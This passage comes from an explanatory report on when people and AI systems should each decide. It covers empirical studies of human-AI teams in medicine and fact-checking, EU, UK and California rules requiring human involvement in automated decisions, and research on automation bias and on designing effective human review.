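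The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the person and AI together did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. They did 0.19 better when the task was to create something open-ended, such as a text or an image, but with only 34 results the gain was not statistically significant. Drafting a technical reply is a creation task that contains several decisions, so a firm could get help with the wording and still end up with a less accurate diagnosis.

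In *AutoAnalysis*, a later synthesis that covers generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026, the synthesis had 1,955 results from 420 papers. As in the earlier synthesis, people and AI together did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from 171 results in 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI system by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 when eight outlying experiments are excluded.

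The newer analysis also found that combinations did better when people and AI systems handled different parts of the work. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments in which researchers assigned separate subtasks in advance, too few to tell whether this helped. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the new finding as a hypothesis, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, the finding is consistent with assigning each decision separately.

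How a firm should use these averages depends on its options. AI help usually improves the result when a person has to make the decision. But if the firm can automate the decision and the AI system is clearly better than the person, adding a person has usually reduced accuracy. Neither average is a direct comparison between having the person lead and having the person review.

### Dividing the cases

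An organisation can give some cases to a person and others to an AI system, instead of putting both on every case. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this with 227 professional radiologists who assessed chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with the AI system's estimated probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both, and always made the decision themselves. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, which is a good benchmark but not proof of what was wrong with the patient.

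The AI system, which saw only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Showing the radiologists its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, but giving them the clinical history reduced their average deviation from the experts by 4 per cent.

The radiologists' estimates moved closer to the AI system's predictions, so they had not ignored it. Their estimates improved when the system was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when it was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI system's evidence too little weight compared with their own, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. If a radiologist thinks she sees a shadow and the AI system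 also flags a possible one, she may count the same ambiguous patch as two pieces of evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues went on to calculate who should decide each case, given the AI system's prediction. They priced a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and, from the radiologists' own recommendations, estimated that a false alarm costs about half as much as a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the results were:

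- If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI system should decide almost every case alone.
- As the cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists, up to 51 per cent of them.
- Most of the cases that go to a radiologist should go to one who does not see the AI system's prediction.

The best arrangement was therefore usually the radiologist alone or the AI system alone, and seldom a radiologist with AI assistance. Better training might change this, because many more cases would have gone to the two together if the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly. The division was also calculated from experimental data, one condition at a time, and no hospital has tried it on patients. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), a later analysis of part of the same data, likewise favoured the AI system alone as human time became more expensive.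 When human time was free, choosing the arrangement case by case raised the score by only 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) also put a division of this kind into practice, in an experiment where members of the public judged whether statements were true. In the first stage, 1,501 participants saw an AI system's estimate and got 73.5 per cent of the statements right, almost exactly what they would have scored by copying it. But they did worse than the AI system where it was confident and better where it was not.

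The researchers then tested five arrangements on new participants. In the best one, the AI system judged the statements it was confident about, and people judged the uncertain ones. Showing those people the AI system's estimate made no detectable difference. But when people had to judge every statement, seeing the estimate helped them significantly.

In a revision of August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing the GPT-4o they had used with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The best arrangement still sent some statements to people but was only negligibly more accurate than full automation. A division of labour can therefore go out of date within two years, and whoever has command over use should recalculate it when the model changes.

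Dividing cases by confidence requires a suitable score, which the support chatbot in the previous section lacked. The fact-checking system's estimates were calibrated, meaning that of the statements it rated 90 per cent likely to be true, about 90 per cent were true.

### Who answers first

When a person and an AI system both work on a case, the order may matter. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American doctors written descriptions of patients and a version of GPT-4 with instructions for joint diagnosis. In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI system's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical databases, then saw the AI system's opinion and could revise their answers. The doctors who answered first led in the sense used here, while those who saw the AI system's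 analysis first were closer to reviewing, although they still had to write their own analysis. In both groups, the doctor decided the final answer.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with ordinary resources only | 75% |
| Doctor first, then the AI system | 82% |
| AI system first, then the doctor | 85% |
| AI system alone | 87% |

Doctors scored clearly higher with the AI system, used either way, than with ordinary resources. The difference between the two ways was not statistically significant, but the trial could detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient's care, doctors who saw the AI system's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. The AI system alone had the highest average score, but its lead could have been due to chance.

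The trial's result is evidence against assuming that the person should always go first, but it is limited because the trial used written cases on which the AI system did very well. An arrangement that moves doctors towards the AI system's answer will look good when that answer is usually right. The trial did not test what happens when the AI system is systematically wrong, which is when an independent first answer should help most.

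The second opinion was also less independent than its name suggests. *From Tool to Teammate*, the trial's preprint, reports that doctors in that group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI system's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of the second-opinion cases, compared with 3 per cent when the system had gone first. A doctor who takes such agreement as confirmation may only be seeing their own answer repeated. The obvious fix is to have the AI system commit to its answer before it receives the doctor's.

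Leading also did not always stop doctors from changing a good answer for the worse. After seeing the second opinion, doctors improved their score on diagnosis and next steps in 36 per cent of cases and lowered it in 8 per cent. Everett and colleagues call for an assessment of how often these worse answers would harm patients before anyone deploys a system like this.

### Deciding how many people look

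MASAI, the largest of these trials, used the AI system differently. It randomised 105,915 women in Swedish breast cancer screening to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the mammograms with low and intermediate scores. Two read those with high scores and also received the software's decision support. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of the examinations went to a single reader.

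The software decided how many radiologists would read each woman's images, and the radiologists judged them. No woman received an all-clear from software alone. If the software wrongly gave a woman a low score, one radiologist still read her images instead of two.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the main early results. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, with no significant rise in false positives and 44.2 per cent less reading work. Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them does not by itself show a benefit. The final analysis therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and the earlier screening may have missed.

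Gommers and colleagues published that analysis in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI support detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent under standard reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Interval cancers were 12 per cent less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the new arrangement was no worse on this measure, and weaker evidence that it was better.

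MASAI cannot show whether the gain came from sending risky cases to two readers or from the decision support, because the AI group had both. It also did not test the software alone, but another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that cancer detection in that study was no worse than with standard reading when an AI system replaced one of the two radiologists, or when it read alone. The AI system alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading (95 per cent confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04).

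Detection rates alone should not determine whether a person leads or only reviews. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 past British mammograms and counted cancers that appeared over the following 39 months. The system detected 54.1 per cent of them, compared with 43.7 per cent for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3 per cent against 95.2 per cent, which means about 9 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. A screening service has to decide how many more false alarms to accept for each extra cancer detected.

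The researchers ran the same system on new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the score at which the system flagged a mammogram. A hospital that lets software decide who gets a second reader needs someone to check that score on its own patients before the first reading, and again whenever the equipment or software changes.

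## Which decisions the law keeps for a person

Where someone has a legal right to a human decision, a person may have to take part even if a cost comparison favours software working alone or the software makes fewer mistakes. Few laws go that far. Most of the rules below require that a person be able to intervene, and let the organisation choose whether anyone approves each output beforehand.

### Why a law may require a person

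Lawmakers often call for a human in the loop without specifying what that person should do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind. One person can fill several of these roles, but the roles require different powers at different points in a decision.

The most obvious role for a person is to reduce errors. Michigan's unemployment agency once left fraud detection to a system called MIDAS. With no person involved, MIDAS accused claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not check, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not reply. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit later found 93 per cent of these accusations to be wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

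The reviewers may have handled different cases, so the gap does not measure their effect. A process in which nearly half the accusations are false is also a poor safeguard. Still, the example shows that to catch errors, a reviewer needs to see the case before the agency takes the money and to have evidence other than the software's accusation.

Some errors can't be caught by checking the same file again. Software may calculate the risk of an operation as if the patient can have a blood transfusion, and a doctor can correct for that only if they know the patient is a Jehovah's Witness. Facial recognition has been less accurate for Black women than for white men, and a reviewer who checks one match at a time may never notice. To find and correct that kind of bias, someone has to see results across many cases and have the power to change or withdraw the system.

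Dignity can justify a human decision even when it brings no gain in accuracy. In the strong version of this argument, letting a machine make an important decision about people treats them as objects, and a human decision is more respectful simply because a human makes it. A person would then have to decide every case. Crootof and colleagues cite the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who calls this view "anachronistic", and they find a weaker version more palatable. In that version, dignity depends on what the human decision-maker does, such as considering unusual circumstances or listening to an objection. A hearing after the decision might be enough for that.

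Someone who loses a job or is refused a loan also needs reasons, to accept the decision or contest it. The person who gives the reasons can get involved after the system has produced a result, but must understand how the system reached it and be able to change it, or the explanation is only a rationalisation. Crootof and colleagues cite research in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although where the data came from affected their opinion far more.

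A law may also be meant to make someone answerable for the result. Crootof and colleagues consider it fair to hold a person responsible if that person had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision, but without those the person merely takes the blame.

Other roles require less of the person. Someone who is there in case the system breaks down must be able to stop it but need not approve anything. Someone who is there to slow things down, for instance by approving each trade in a fast-moving market, can be useful without ever finding a mistake. When the purpose is to protect jobs, or to show that somebody has done something about AI, what the person does hardly matters. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are there for show.

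### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain products already regulated under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text, including amendments up to 27 July 2026.

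The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must match the oversight measures to the system's risk, autonomy and context, and can build them into the product, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or both. A company that sells hiring software might build in a button that reverses a rejection, and specify that recruiters read each application before they see its score.

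As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

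Being able to disregard an output is different from having to approve it. A bank's software could grant and refuse loans by itself while an officer monitored the results and reversed some of them. This arrangement could comply with Article 14 if that level of oversight suited the risk, although data protection law might still forbid it. The officer would be like the pilot at EASA's Level 2A, who can abort an automatic landing without having approved it.

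Similarly, according to the Act's explanatory text, high-risk systems should help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene" (*Recital 73*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The wording is close to Muller's on human command but covers much less, since an overseer who may intervene in a credit model has no say in whether the bank should have one.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 does require prior approval in one situation, remote biometric identification. This means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station's cameras with a watchlist. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

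The reason, given in Recital 73, is that a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified. The recital also limits the burden of the checks. The two people may work for different organisations, one of them may be the system's operator, and an automatic log of their checks can be enough.

How much a second check helps depends on how "separately" the two reviewers work. Suppose that each reviewer wrongly accepts 20 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4 per cent. But because they are looking at the same blurred face, they will probably make some of the same mistakes, especially if the second reviewer can see that the first has already clicked "confirm". A second check also leads to more true matches being rejected, because either reviewer can block a match. If each wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true matches, the pair will reject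 almost 10 per cent.

In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the two-person rule does not apply where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception covers the situations in which a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Anyone setting up such a system for a police force or border agency has to check national law as well as the Act to know whether the rule applies.

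### The deployer's duties and the new dates

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to take steps to ensure that they use an AI system according to its instructions, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also suspend the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a serious enough risk. The provider makes intervention possible, but an override button is little use if nobody has permission to press it, so the deployer has to fill in the earlier "who can stop it" column with someone who is able to act.

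People who oversee an automated system need real authority over its use, as a failure in England shows. In 2020 the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The paper adds that even people with formal authority may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right.

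Article 26 also requires police who use biometric identification to search recordings for a particular suspect to obtain authorisation in advance or within 48 hours, with some exceptions. The authorisation covers the search rather than its output, so it is a form of command over use. Officers still have to judge whether the person in the recording is the suspect.

None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. A bank's credit-scoring model falls under the earlier date. Annex III does not cover drafting replies to customers about pumps, so the machinery firm's rule that an engineer must approve every reply will probably remain its own choice.

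### When a score is the decision

EU data protection law already limits what the bank can automate. The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) sets out Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in full. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

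An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

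A person can therefore be involved either during the decision or after it. If a loan officer takes a real part in deciding, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not restrict it. If the bank validly automates the decision under a contract or with consent, an officer must be available afterwards to anyone who objects. That officer needs time to hear the applicant and the power to reverse the result, but does not need to look at applications that nobody contests.

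In *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the person who made the decision and the software that influenced it were in different companies. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the case, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

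The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this argument. If only the lender decides, the rules on automated decisions do not require SCHUFA to explain its scoring. The lender would have to explain it but does not know how the score was calculated, so the applicant could be left without an explanation.

The Court of Justice agreed that treating the score as mere preparation would make Article 22 easy to get round. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The Court ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so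 it applies even if nobody invokes it.

This changes how to fill in an authority table. A lender's table might have one row for the credit score and, below it, a row for the loan that says "AI system proposes, loan officer decides". If the officers nearly always follow the score, producing it may already count as a decision in the legal sense, and the scoring company would then need one of the three exceptions. The referring court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because it regulated only the use of scores, not their creation.

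The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A high rate of agreement is a warning but is weak evidence by itself, because officers who examine each application carefully will also often agree with a good model. The lender would do better to record what else the officers looked at and which cases they decided differently. The Court also left open how far its reasoning applies to a bank that uses its own model. Such a bank has the information needed to explain the score, so there is no gap between companies, but its decisions may still be solely automated if the officer's part is a formality.

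The EDPS advises deployers to handle this doubt cautiously. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, deployers should presume automation, which means treating the system as if it were operating by itself and overseeing it accordingly. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS paper does not offer a legal interpretation, so the presumption is good practice and not an addition to Article 22.

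In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, in a package separate from the changes to the AI Act. An organisation that relies on the exact wording of an exception should check the current text.

### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but has since replaced it with section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. An organisation may now make most significant decisions by automated means alone. It must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

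The law still bans organisations from fully automating significant decisions that use sensitive data, unless they have either explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest. They also may not fully automate a significant decision if they rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for using personal data for purposes such as preventing crime.

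A decision is solely automated under the Act if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The government can also specify by regulations what counts. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it.

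LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public services, distinguishes two jobs that human review does in UK law. The first is to help determine whether a decision is solely automated, and for this an officer must influence the decision before it takes effect. The second is a task the law requires in its own right: someone must reconsider the decision when the resident objects. If a council gives both jobs to the same officer, the resident may reasonably doubt that the person who signed the original decision will look at it afresh.

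The same section of the Act sets different standards for the police and the intelligence services. Police may skip the usual safeguards where this is necessary for reasons such as protecting an investigation or national security, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". This is much easier to provide than meaningful involvement, since it seems to be enough that an officer could have rejected the result, even if they never looked at it.

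The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a new regulator in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. Parliament's announcement of the report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed* (2026), says that the mere presence of a human in the loop "is not sufficient" for meaningful involvement or intervention.

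Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, explains that the Committee instead wants a reviewer who knows enough, and is independent enough, to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. This matters because an independent opinion changes nothing if the payment has already gone out.

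These are recommendations, and the Act has not changed. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments. The campaign group gave evidence to the inquiry and supports new legislation.

### California and platform workers

California's privacy regulations, as approved in September 2025, define human involvement more precisely. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A reviewer who sees only a score and an "approve" button would struggle to do the required analysis.

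The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. If a qualifying person is involved, the technology falls outside this definition and the business avoids the regulations' duties, including notifying consumers. California therefore reserves no decision for a person, but it gives businesses a reason to involve one. Crootof and colleagues list this kind of regulatory arbitrage among the ways law already encourages organisations to put people in the loop. The three requirements matter because a business might add a reviewer to escape the rules and take little interest in what the reviewer does. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

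The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers digital labour platforms, such as apps that assign rides or deliveries. It requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. If a courier's ratings fall, software may flag the account, but a person must decide on any suspension before it takes effect.

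Platforms must also have enough competent, trained people to oversee their automated systems, and those people must have the authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing this work, which addresses the fear of consequences that the EDPS describes. Article 14 of the AI Act has no such protection. A worker can ask for a review of certain decisions, including a suspension, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so a platform has to check the rules in each country where it operates.

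The directive allows the person to start from the software's recommendation. A manager who spends five seconds on each suspension still counts, at least on paper, as a human making the decision. In the terms used earlier, the directive requires case approval but does not require the human to lead.

### The rules compared

More than one rule can apply to the same decision. A lender in the EU must comply with Article 22 of the GDPR now, and from December 2027 its credit-scoring system must also meet the AI Act's requirements. "Prior approval" in the table means a person must act before the decision takes effect.

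| Rule and status | Decision reserved for a person | What the person must be able to do | Prior approval required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, general rule; from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | None in particular | Monitor and interpret the system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14, biometric check; from 2 December 2027 | Acting on a remote biometric match | Verify and confirm the match separately from a second person | Yes, by two people, unless the exception for policing, borders, migration and asylum applies |
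| EU AI Act, Article 26, police searches of recordings; from 2 December 2027 | Using biometric identification to search for a particular suspect | Authorise or refuse the search | Yes, or authorisation within 48 hours, with some exceptions |
| GDPR, Article 22; in force | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, sometimes including a score | Take a real part in the decision; under the contract and consent exceptions, hear objections and intervene | A person must take part beforehand, unless an exception applies |
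| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D; in force since 5 February 2026 | Mainly significant decisions that use sensitive data | Have meaningful involvement; for other automated decisions, intervene on request | Only for the restricted decisions, where a person must take part beforehand unless an exception applies |
| California privacy regulations; existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 | None | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and change the decision | No, but a business that uses human involvement to stay outside the rules needs it beforehand |
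| EU Platform Work Directive; national laws due by 2 December 2026 | Restricting, suspending or ending a worker's account or contract, or doing equivalent harm | Take the decision and override automated ones | Yes |

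## Designing the review so that the reviewer judges

A reviewer with the legal power to intervene can still miss a mistake. The machinery firm's support engineer is allowed to reject any draft but may still approve a wrong pressure setting because it looks plausible. Whether the engineer catches the error depends largely on the design of the review: what the engineer sees first, which button takes more work, how many drafts are waiting, and what happens to someone who rejects one.

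### Why reviewers with full authority miss errors

Seeing an answer pulls a person's own judgement towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. In their final answers, the experts gave the AI system's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one. The AI system's estimates made them more accurate overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct initial assessment at a rate of about 7 per cent.

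Less experienced people seem more vulnerable. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. The estimate either agreed with expert opinion or was deliberately wrong. The residents then recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

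| Residents | Right next step when the AI estimate was right | Right next step when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage (10) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced (10) | 90.7% | 89.3% |

In the malignant cases, early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 92 to 48 per cent. They had less confidence in the wrong estimates (a median of 3 out of 5) than in the right ones (4), but often followed the wrong ones anyway. Advanced residents rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at 1. The size of the drop may be different in a hospital, because the residents in the study read text instead of images and about half of the estimates were wrong.

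Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that it is rational for reviewers to shift their attention to other things when a system is reliable. If nothing goes wrong for a while, this can turn into what earlier researchers called "learned carelessness".

The evidence on how quickly this happens is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, so experience protected them less than it did the advanced residents.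 Every reader saw the 10 correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop they caused.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether the first items people review affect how well they check later ones. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that the researchers presented as an AI system's work. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. This made no clear difference to how well participants checked the next seven, though three items may be too few to form a habit.

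As a system improves, the errors that remain can also become harder to spot. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained reviewers pairs of faces, including pairs of different people that commercial face recognition software had wrongly matched. Reviewers missed 8.5 per cent of the false matches the software made at a loose security setting, but 21 per cent of those it still made at a strict one, because the faces looked more alike. Automation bias can't explain the difference, since the reviewers never saw the software's decision.

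The stricter setting is still much safer. In a million comparisons of different people, software that allows one false match in 1,000 makes 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who miss 8.5 per cent let 85 through. At one in 100,000, the software makes 10, and reviewers who miss 21 per cent let about 2 through. The system can therefore become safer even as reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors, but a firm that expects them to keep catching 90 per cent will be wrong.

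Some errors are hard to catch at any setting because the reviewer has to understand the subject to notice them. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82 per cent of figures with a wrong digit, but only 31 per cent of those that broke the rules for what counts as an emission. By analogy, an engineer may spot a misspelt part number but miss that a procedure is for the wrong type of seal.

### When reviewers know that the system discriminates

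In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers would correct an AI system that they knew might discriminate. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report their experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to.

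Of these professionals, 460 decided alone and 474 had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 had advice from a generic system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, and showed them on screen how each applicant's gender and nationality had affected the grade.

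The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one. The discriminatory system also biased their choices against Italians, while the fair system did not remove bias over nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. When the system graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Their own preferences mattered as much with AI advice as without it. Both descriptions can be partly right, since advice that people follow only weakly can still shift the overall result across thousands of decisions. The experiment paid professionals according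 to how well the people they chose performed, so correcting discrimination could cost them money.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI-assisted pathology in which adopting a wrong AI answer caused harm in only 0.2 per cent of observations. Those observations include cases in which the AI system was right and could not have misled anyone, so the figure isn't comparable with the residents' results on deliberately wrong estimates. The trial does show that a good system may mislead its users only rarely overall, even if some of them would follow it when it is wrong.

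### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if they meet four conditions. Each suggests something for the machinery firm to build into its review:

| Condition | What it means | Design choice for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change the outcome | A rejection stops the reply, and no timer sends it anyway |
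| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation, the risk and how to reduce it | The engineer sees the fault codes and manual pages, and forms a view before reading the draft |
| Self-control | The person can choose a course of action and follow it through | A daily limit on drafts keeps the engineer from becoming too tired to concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | The firm does not reward engineers for approving quickly |

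Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the task. On this account, someone who meets the first three is morally responsible for the result. An engineer who has ten seconds per draft and no access to the manual therefore bears little of the blame for a bad reply, even if the log records their approval. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues kept the same four conditions in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 expert seminar, and added that members of a team can share the work of oversight.

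In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to check an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each. They had 20 minutes in total, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began regrading everything, as they were used to doing, then realised that they could not finish. Participants described feeling frustrated, useless or bored, and one felt bad about taking away points that the AI system had awarded.

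Another participant looked for students whom the AI system had wrongly failed, and enjoyed the work more because it seemed to matter. The graders wanted a clear role, some insight into the system's reasoning, and contact with other reviewers. The study did not measure how many errors they caught, but it suggests that "check these" is a poor instruction. The machinery firm could instead tell its engineers to look first for wrong pressures, wrong pump models and missing safety steps.

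### Record a judgement before showing the AI's answer

The firm can hide the draft until the engineer has read the customer's message and entered a likely cause, a next step and how sure they are. Sterz and colleagues suggest this order because the engineer can't anchor on an answer they haven't seen. They cite research in which making people think for themselves first partly countered anchoring, but people liked the system less.

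People who make their own judgement first can still abandon it after seeing an AI system's feedback. In a 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted images before receiving AI feedback. The feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a drop of 9.6 points among students. Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse if they had seen the AI's answer first. The trial of doctors described earlier compared the two orders and found no clear difference in overall scores.

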